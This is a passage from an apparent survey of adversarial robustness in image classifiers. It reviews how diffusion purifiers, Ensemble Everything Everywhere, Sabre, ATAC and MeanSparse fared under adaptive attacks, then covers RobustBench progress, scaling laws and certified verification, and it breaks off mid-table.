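$$\text{average accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{survival of }M\text{ tries}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{M}.$$

Average accuracy does not show how well a defence holds up against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose one defence has an 80% chance of classifying each image correctly on any try, while another is always right on 80 images out of 100 and always wrong on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 80%, but the share of images classified correctly on all ten of ten tries is 11% for the first defence and 80% for the second.

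In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues measured both quantities for three diffusion purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The third purifier, LM, searches directly for a more probable image nearby.

| Purifier | Clean, average (%) | Clean, all ten tries (%) | Attack at 8/255, average (%) | Attack at 8/255, all ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98 | 76.56 | 42.54 | 22.66 |
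| GDMP | 93.26 | 83.79 | 41.64 | 27.54 |
| LM | 87.77 | 74.61 | 16.15 | 8.01 |

Even without a perturbation, DiffPure misclassified more than 23% of images at least once in ten tries. Under attack, it classified 22.66% of images correctly on all ten tries, far more than the 0.02% expected if every image had the same 42.54% chance of being classified correctly on each try. Some images must therefore withstand the attack on nearly every try, while others fail on most. At an l2 budget of 0.5, where DiffPure's average accuracy had seemed solid, the average in this test was 74.49%, but only 41.41% of images were classified correctly on all ten tries.

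Wang and colleagues also found that EOT's gradient averaging works if most random draws share a weakness, but not if different draws are fooled by opposite changes to the input. Suppose brightening a patch fools the defence on 60% of draws and darkening it fools the defence on the other 40%. If the gradient is $+1$ on the first group and $-1.5$ on the second, the average is $0.6\times1-0.4\times1.5=0$, and the attack leaves the patch unchanged. An attacker who ignores the smaller group and brightens the patch succeeds on 60% of draws.

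DiffHammer alternates between estimating which of the purifier's random draws a single perturbation could fool together and taking a gradient step that gives those draws more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the classifier's input and backpropagates the result through only one of the purifications. DiffPure's average accuracy was 52.73% under PGD with ordinary averaging, about ten points higher than under DiffHammer. Backpropagating every gradient separately lowered accuracy under DiffHammer by another 3.5 points but took about ten times as long.

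GDMP's accuracy under attack was 24.06% in Lee and Kim's test and 41.64% in this one. The two tests used different attacks and probably different settings of the defence, so the lower figure may not apply to both versions.

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure also improves adversarially trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues combined two such classifiers with each of the three purifiers. Under the strongest attack on each combination, no combination had higher average accuracy than its classifier alone. Adding DiffPure lowered one model's average accuracy from 60.0% to 51.75%, and only about 35% of images were classified correctly in all ten tries.

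A defender could limit the number of tries an attacker gets, or purify each input many times and take a vote over the answers. Voting would make the answers steadier, but it would multiply the computing time and make the defence behave more like a fixed model, so an attacker could target it as if it were one.

Later papers have not settled the question. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks also act on the diffusion model itself, so purification does not necessarily turn an adversarial image back into a natural one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still lists the randomness of purification as a reason for concern about gradient masking. The evidence from Lee and Kim and from DiffHammer suggests that diffusion purification makes an ordinary classifier harder to attack, but provides much less l-infinity robustness than the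 adversarial training it had seemed to surpass.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that needs neither a separate purifier nor adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, scales them back to full size and feeds them to the network as one stack. Small classifiers attached to many inner layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores.

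CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores across the layers so that the highest is 0. The final score of a class is its $k$-th highest value across the layers, with $k=3$ in the public code. This prevents one overconfident layer from deciding the result, as an example with $k=2$ shows. Suppose two layers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 3) and (4, 3), while an attacker has pushed a third layer to (1, 9). A plain average favours "dog", by 5 to 3.3. After the first shift, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−8, 0), and the second shift changes nothing. The second-highest value is 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so CrossMax chooses "cat".

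Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy at 8/255 of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The defence also seemed to pass an informal test for gradient masking. When they started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, recognisable features of that class appeared, as often happens with robust models.

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published an attack on multi-resolution self-ensembles that they said reduced accuracy to near zero. Their code ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the perturbation to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found maximum changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three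 and 30.5/255 after four. The limit after 20 rounds was 160/255, which is enough to turn every image plain grey, so low accuracy at that size is not evidence against the defence. Fort found the error in December 2024, and Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged it within days.

The corrected paper has a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), and three more authors, who had attacked the defence independently. It states that the perturbations had been ten times too large. Fort's figure of 20 is compatible with this, because 20 is the most the code allowed and one of his examples reached 83/255.

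| | First version, November 2024 | Fort's note, January 2025 | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest perturbation | Up to 160/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Model | Demonstration code | Stronger ensemble of all 54 layers | Trained with the official code |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Near zero | Over 20%, preliminary | 13.6% |

CrossMax picks single values from a table of scores, so only a few layers contribute to any one gradient, and which ones do can change at every step. The random changes to the image also made the loss fluctuate. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for adversarial images on a copy of the model that takes a plain average instead of using CrossMax, then tested those images on the real defence. Each row of the results table adds to the attack in the row above, except for AutoAttack and the last row. All figures are for the same 100 test images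 of each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Search without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Pool with a separate Auto-PGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The correction changed the conclusion from almost no robustness to a little robustness. The final figures come from only 100 images, so they could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to restore the original claim. Fort's higher result is for a stronger model, and he describes it as preliminary.

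Fort also objects that some successful attacks within 8/255 change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly chose the model's labels, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If the true class has changed, the image is not an adversarial example and should not count against the defence. But two selected pictures shown to one audience can't establish how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable features of the new class in some of their own attacked images but not in others.

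They also checked the original evaluation with a unit test from earlier work. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack, so any failure must be due to the attack. The original attack passed on only 60% of images, so the test would have shown that it was too weak before anyone designed a better one.

### Sabre

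Errors in a defence's own code can make it look far too strong, whereas the error in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere made that defence look too weak. Sabre filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Alec Diallo and Paul Patras published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024 and claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded on only 11% of images.

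In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) first points out results that no correct evaluation could produce. The defence paper reported about 92.66% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, which is large enough for the attacker to erase the image. On a speech dataset, it reported that accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Its comparison with an adversarially trained MNIST model was also faulty, because it gave that model about 30% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, where the known figure is around 90%.

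The designers released four versions of the code in turn, and Carlini broke each by changing one line:

| Release | Why the original attack failed | Change | CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA replaced gradients that were already usable | Remove BPDA | 0 |
| 2 | A faulty rounding function reversed the gradient | Add BPDA | 0 |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the search | 0 |
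| 4 | Steps along the gradient raised accuracy | Reverse the step direction | 4 |

In the second release, the designers wanted a rounding function with a usable slope. For a scaled pixel value $v$ and a small positive constant $c$, their code computes

$$r(v)=v-\big[(1+c)\,v-\lfloor v\rfloor\big]+b=\lfloor v\rfloor-c\,v+b,$$

where $\lfloor v\rfloor$ is $v$ rounded down and $b$ is 0 or 1 depending on which level is nearer. The function climbs as $v$ increases, but only in jumps. Between jumps its slope is $-c$, so the gradient has the wrong sign almost everywhere. PGD uses only the sign and therefore steps away from the adversarial examples.

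The third release rounded values to multiples of 1/7, which has the same effect as the zero-gradient preprocessor described earlier. Carlini left the rounding out while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test. He tested the second release on a model he had trained himself, because the designers had not yet provided one, but he tested the third on their own model. On MNIST, the second release rounded every pixel to black or white and kept 79% accuracy. Earlier work had reported 87% for the same rounding without Sabre.

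In their reply, the designers say they used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that attacks designed for Sabre were outside the paper's scope. They accept that an attack at a budget of 0.5 could succeed in theory, but answer that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the perturbation. They are right, which is why their figure measured the attack's failure and not the defence's robustness. They also placed gradient-free attacks outside their white-box threat model. Carlini replies that an attacker who has the gradients can ignore the gradients.

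### Saving and rechecking the images

Both disputes could have been much shorter if each side had published its attacked images. An adversarial example is evidence that anyone can check without trusting the code that produced it. For every original image $x$ with true class $y$ and saved image $x'$, a separate program needs to test only three conditions under an l-infinity budget:

$$\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le x'_i\le1\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \arg\max_c f(x')_c\ne y.$$

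If all three conditions hold, the image is a valid failure, however the attacker found it. Zhang and colleagues adopted this practice in their corrected PGD attack. One script saves the final images, and another loads them, compares them with the original data and runs the original defence. Checking the distance condition would have exposed their first error immediately. This condition must apply only to the final image. Their Auto-PGD attack deliberately searches at three times the budget, then at twice the budget, and finally at the budget of 8/255, which is legitimate because the saved images are within the limit.

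Ordinary image files store whole brightness levels, so saving an adversarial image rounds its values and can change the size of the perturbation. If the original image also has whole levels, rounding can't push an l-infinity change of at most 8 levels above 8. Under l2, however, rounding all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can lengthen the perturbation by up to 0.11, over a fifth of the usual budget. The program should therefore measure the distance again after loading the file, or save unrounded numbers.

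If a defence is randomised, the final classification needs fresh random draws, because the attack may have stopped at an image that was misclassified only by chance. The second program should classify each image many times and report both the average accuracy and the share of images classified correctly on every one of a stated number of tries.

Defenders can't prove their claims with saved images in the same way, but they can show that the attack succeeds in cases where it must. They can run the unit test with planted adversarial examples, and they can raise the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to chance. Publishing the images lets others confirm a break quickly. Carlini sent Sabre's designers the images that fooled the fourth release, but reports that they were unwilling to check them.

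### ATAC

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, propose a recent test-time defence for CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog". ATAC makes five extra versions of the picture, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. Let $f_x$ be the vector of the original and $f_{x_i}$ the vector of version $i$. ATAC computes the differences and their average,

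$$d_i=f_x-f_{x_i},\qquad \bar d=\tfrac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i.$$

If the differences point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to $\bar d$ above 0.85, ATAC treats the picture as adversarial and replaces its vector with $f_x+7\bar d$. Otherwise it leaves the vector alone. The idea is that flips and rotations partly undo an adversarial perturbation and so reveal the direction back to the original meaning. By this reasoning, the vector should move towards the average of the altered versions, but the formula as printed moves it away.

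The main experiment used untargeted PGD with ten steps at 4/255 on 13 datasets. ATAC's average accuracy under attack was 80.94%, compared with 33.05% for the best earlier defence. But on all 13 datasets, ATAC was more accurate under attack than on clean images, where it averaged 60.2%. On Country211, a dataset for predicting the country where a photograph was taken, its accuracy was 16.45% on clean images and 65.55% under attack.

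These can't be robust accuracies, because robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. True robust accuracy is at most 60.2% on average and at most 16.45% on Country211. Sabre's results showed the same warning sign. Su and Balogh partly explain ATAC's results by reporting that it exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks. A perturbation that pushes the picture away from its true class apparently leaves a trace from which ATAC can recover that class.

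ATAC's designers therefore also tested attacks that reduce or remove this flaw, as well as adaptive attacks. They report that ATAC still does better than other test-time defences, and they call its robustness to adaptive attacks nontrivial. Readers of the headline figures would expect a much stronger claim. These are the designers' own tests, and the record of earlier test-time defences is a good reason to wait for independent tests before relying on the results.

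ATAC should be easier to test than diffusion purification. Its five transformations are fixed and it needs only six passes through the image encoder, so an attacker can compute exact gradients without being limited by randomness or memory. The only discontinuity is the similarity threshold of 0.85, below which the correction doesn't start. An attacker could run PGD through the whole calculation with the correction switched on, or search for a perturbation that keeps the similarity below the threshold.

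## What adversarial training has achieved

Most of the defences described so far lost much or all of their claimed robustness under a better attack. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it, has held up far better. Between 2018 and 2024, work on this method raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, from 44% to 74%.

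### RobustBench and its rules

The main record of this progress is RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. It ranks models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under l-infinity perturbations, and for CIFAR-10 under l2 perturbations. Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as blur, which involve no attacker. Their score is the average accuracy over several types and strengths of corruption. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 defended models in the four l-infinity and l2 rankings.

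A defence must satisfy three rules to enter:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must in general not be zero. Gradient attacks fail on models with zero gradients, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker.
- It must always give the same answer for the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and robust accuracy needs a different definition if the answer can change between tries.
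- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. The project's documentation makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. The maintainers say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. They also require a public paper and normally the trained model, on which they run AutoAttack (the standard pool of four attacks) themselves.

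Each model has two robustness scores, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted test has found. The CIFAR-10 ranking uses the best known accuracy. AutoAttack issues a warning if its gradient-free part, Square Attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows the l-infinity record for CIFAR-10 over time, up to the RobustBench ranking of 2 April 2026. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width multiplier.

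| Year | Main addition | Network | Clean (%) | Best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
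| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2023 | Modified network architecture | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The first model is by Mądry and colleagues. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss if the model's output on an altered image differs from its output on the original. The last model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

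Better training methods account for a large part of the gain. WideResNet-34-10, the architecture of the 2018 model, had reached 58.04% by 2022, 14 points more than in 2018, without training on extra or generated images.

Larger networks help too. One 2021 paper trained four networks with a million generated images each. The smallest, PreActResNet-18, reached 56.66%, WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.73%, and WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%. The deeper WideResNet-106-16 gained only another 0.38 points.

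The effect of data is clearest for WideResNet-70-16. Its best known accuracy was 57.14% in 2020 without additional images, 64.20% with a million generated images and 66.10% with 100 million. In 2023 it reached 70.69% with only 50 million images, which came from better diffusion models. Other details of training changed between these papers, so data does not explain all of the differences, but they suggest that the quality of generated images matters as well as their number.

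Bartoldson and colleagues combined a larger network, more generated images and longer training. Their record model has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million generated images during training, some of them more than once. The training data included one real CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, a very large number for a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

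Much of this computation goes into making the adversarial examples. An ordinary training step requires about as much computation as three forward passes through the network. With TRADES and ten PGD steps, the count is as follows:

1. Computing the output on the clean image takes 1 forward pass.
2. Ten PGD steps take the equivalent of 20, since each needs a forward pass and a gradient for the image.
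3. Computing the loss on the clean and altered images takes 2.
4. Computing the gradient for the weights from both images takes the equivalent of 4.

The total is 27, nine times as much as ordinary training.

The ranking uses the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, which are only a sample of the pictures a model might meet. For an accuracy of 73.71%, the standard error from this sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7371\times 0.2629}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0044,$$

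or 0.44 points. The rise of almost 30 points since 2018 is therefore far too large to be chance, but a difference of half a point between two models may be. The formula also ignores the fact that researchers have compared models on the same images for years and may have favoured ideas that happen to suit them. Croce and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation in 2021. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally also had higher robust accuracy on variations of the dataset, under the same kind of attack.

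### MeanSparse

By AutoAttack accuracy alone, the CIFAR-10 record would be 75.28%. It would belong to MeanSparse, an operation that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. They first pass the training images through the network and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, a group of internal values that respond to the same feature. MeanSparse then replaces every value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself:

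$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a channel has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4, and $\alpha=0.25$. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 then become 0.5, while 0.63 stays as it is. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

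The operation has a slope of zero inside the band, like the rounding of pixels in the earlier example of gradient masking, and a slope of 1 outside it. The network as a whole therefore still has usable gradients and can enter the ranking. The researchers tried several values of $\alpha$ and chose the one that gave the highest measured robustness without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. This method favours any value of $\alpha$ that weakens the attack, whether or not it makes the model more robust.

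Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. To check whether the gain was real, they tested a small adversarially trained network, ResNet-18, with a gradient-free attack and an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack added to PGD's objective a penalty for changing values inside the bands, to steer the search towards changes that MeanSparse does not block.

| $\alpha$ | Clean (%) | Auto-PGD (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) | Adaptive PGD (%) | Square Attack (%) |
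|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No MeanSparse | 84.59 | 49.12 | 51.56 | 51.56 | 57.37 |
| 0.20 | 84.32 | 50.37 | 53.89 | 53.56 | 60.30 |
| 0.35 | 83.51 | 51.36 | 55.50 | 55.26 | 61.52 |

MeanSparse raises accuracy under every attack in the table, which the researchers take as evidence of real robustness. But the adaptive attack is weaker than ordinary Auto-PGD, leaving accuracy 3 to 4 points higher. The penalty also leaves the flat bands in place, so the gradient still vanishes there. Square Attack avoids this problem, but it is the weakest attack in the table and is still much less effective than Auto-PGD against MeanSparse. A warning that depends on Square Attack finding many additional failures could therefore easily fail to trigger.

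The missing test was BPDA. RobustBench lists the results of Auto-PGD with BPDA for two CIFAR-10 versions of MeanSparse:

| Underlying model | Without MeanSparse (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, BPDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |

In both cases an apparent gain becomes a loss, as it did for the CIFAR-100 version. The larger model's loss of 0.61 points is small. Both of its scores come from the same images, so the uncertainty depends on how many images only one of the two versions classifies correctly under attack. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 points if there were 400 such images, and about 0.45 if there were 2,000. It is therefore uncertain whether MeanSparse makes this network worse, but there is no longer any evidence that it improves it.

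The ranking's neural differential equation model lost even more accuracy. It adds SODEF, one of the test-time defences discussed earlier, to the WideResNet-70-16 that held the record in 2021. Its AutoAttack accuracy of 71.28% would have placed it fourth, but adversarial examples transferred from the underlying network reduced this to 64.20%, and it now ranks 16th. An attacker could create these examples with existing techniques by attacking the underlying network, whose gradients were still usable.

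### Results for l2 and ImageNet

The highest AutoAttack scores in the l2 and ImageNet rankings also belong to versions of MeanSparse. Without it, the underlying models have the following scores, according to Amini and colleagues:

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack with MeanSparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 87.28 |
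| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | 62.12 |

The gains are 2.31 and 2.56 points. BPDA lowered the three CIFAR scores for l-infinity by 2.2 to 3.1 points, so a similar attack could erase these gains too. The underlying models' scores are therefore safer estimates of the state of the art in these rankings.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims a much higher ImageNet result, 71.0% under AutoAttack with l-infinity perturbations, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. It also reports that l-infinity training raised l2 accuracy by about 14 points and l1 accuracy by about 13 over the best earlier l-infinity models. These are the developers' own figures. The highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's summary of the ImageNet ranking is 62.12%, so the model evidently wasn't in the ranking in July 2026.

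According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Researchers may have newer models that they haven't submitted, so the lack of later entries doesn't show that progress has stopped. The claim for Wang's 2026 module, which is based on distances to class centres, still rests on Wang's own tests.

### How much further scaling could go

To predict the effect of more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on different amounts and qualities of generated data. They measured data quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Their datasets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

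$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while $E$ remains however large they become. For perfect data, the fitted values are $A=6.69$, $\alpha=0.24$, $B=9.89$, $\beta=0.23$ and $E=0.48$. For data with an FID of 1.65, $B$ is about 7.5 and $E$ about 0.56. A second fitted formula converts loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

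$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

For the record model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They sum to a loss of about 0.70, which gives an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured value. Doubling both the parameters and the images would take four times as much computation and, by the same formula, add only about 1.5 points of accuracy.

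With unlimited perfect data and an unlimited network, only $E$ would remain. Accuracy would then be $1.2575-0.7496\times0.48\approx 0.90$, the paper's predicted ceiling. Another formula the researchers fitted gives $E=0.52$ and a ceiling of about 87%. With data like their better generated sets, the limit is near 84% under either formula. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

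These are very long extrapolations. The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations is billions of times larger than the biggest training run used for the formula, and all the runs used WideResNets and essentially the same training method. A better method could have a different ceiling. The formulas have been more useful at shorter range. They indicated that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data used, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for a 267-million-parameter model trained with about the same amount of computation.

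### Attacked images that people also misread

The predicted ceiling could be a limit of the method, or it could arise because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their record model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the original images too.

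The researchers considered an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. For 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Other invalid images had become too unclear to recognise.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they had also been right on the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling predicted by the scaling law, and the researchers conclude that the ceiling reflects a flaw in the test as well as a weakness of the models.

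The study is better evidence that invalid images exist than it is for the figure of 90%. Its participants were three people from one research team, a small and unrepresentative group. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, so not all their errors on the attacked versions were due to the attack. The record model, which has 93.68% clean accuracy, misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images even without an attack, so many of the images were probably hard to begin with.

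Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corrected figure is probably somewhat too high, because the study looked for invalid images only among the model's failures. An attack may also have changed the apparent class of some images on which the model kept its original answer, and these still count as successes.

This weakens the assumption that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 always preserves the true class on CIFAR-10. It also gives some support to Fort's objection that successful attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had changed what people saw. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The problem may therefore grow as models improve. It can also affect training, since a ten-step training attack made one picture of a horse look partly like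 a dog.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the defended models with that of the best standard model for each dataset, and with that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. "Exact matches" excludes comparisons where the architecture was only similar.

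| Ranking | Models | Compared with best model | Same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparison with the best model overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best model may also have a better architecture. Matching architectures is fairer but imperfect. Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for several common architectures, so 94 of the 184 matched comparisons use a substitute. For example, the smaller WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100 only ten models have an exact match, so the estimated loss there is especially uncertain.

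The clean accuracies in Bunzel's tables match those on RobustBench, but some of the figure captions do not. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. Bunzel measures robustness by AutoAttack accuracy alone, and so names the MeanSparse version of WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. MeanSparse hardly changes clean accuracy, so this choice has little effect on the measured loss of clean accuracy.

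The strongest recent models lose less clean accuracy. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy under l-infinity average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model. Larger networks and more data have raised both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding gap is still 21.21 points.

Combining two networks can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. RobustBench lists MixedNUTS, which combines a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a ResNet-152 and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of generated images has 93.25% and 70.69%. On 10,000 images, the combination therefore makes about 190 fewer errors when the images are unaltered, but about 100 more when they are attacked.

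## Proofs of robustness and their limits

The record of 73.71% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack could still lower it. If a model has a certificate for an image, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. The proof covers only that image, model and budget.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate, encloses the true value from below, as an attack does from above:

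$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench includes a five-layer network from 2020 that was trained to be verifiable. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The network's robustness is known almost exactly, but it is low. Even without an attack, the network classifies only 44.73% of images correctly, about as many as the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues classifies correctly under attack.

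### Bounds on a tiny network

A proof has to cover every allowed image without trying each one. Bound propagation does this by following the whole allowed set through the network, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a margin $m$, which is positive when the answer is right:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad m=h_2-h_1-0.5.$$

At the input $(0.6,\ 0.4)$, the hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0.2 and 1.0, and the margin is 0.3. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.05, $h_1$ stays between 0.1 and 0.3, and $h_2$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The margin is therefore at least $0.9-0.3-0.5=0.10$, which proves that the answer can't change.

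This method, interval bound propagation, is fast but pessimistic. It combines the lowest $h_2$ with the highest $h_1$, although the first needs a low $x_1$ and the second a high one. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a fixed number. If the inputs may change by 0.12, $x_1-x_2$ ranges from −0.04 to 0.44. Over this range $h_1$ lies on or below a straight line, $0.917(x_1-x_2)+0.037$. Substituting the line for $h_1$ gives

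$$m\ \ge\ 0.083\,x_1+1.917\,x_2-0.537,$$

which is never below 0.04 for the allowed inputs. The table shows the lowest margin that each method can guarantee.

| Allowed change | Intervals | Linear bounds | Split into cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

At 0.14 both bounds are negative but the network is still robust, so a negative bound does not prove that an adversarial example exists. Branch and bound proves robustness here by splitting the problem where $h_1$ switches off. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the margin is $2x_2-0.5$, which is at least 0.02. If $x_1<x_2$, then $h_1=0$ and the margin is at least 0.22. At 0.16 the margin in the first case falls to −0.02 at the input $(0.6,\ 0.24)$, which is an adversarial example.

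With enough time, branch and bound ends in either a proof or a counterexample, so it is a complete method. Bounds alone are conservative and may fail to certify an image that is robust. Splitting on an undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce about a billion. Verifiers therefore split a case further only if its bounds are still inconclusive.

### How large a network can be

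Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how the leading programs performed on common tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results on four sets of image classifiers were:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
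|---|---|---|---|---|
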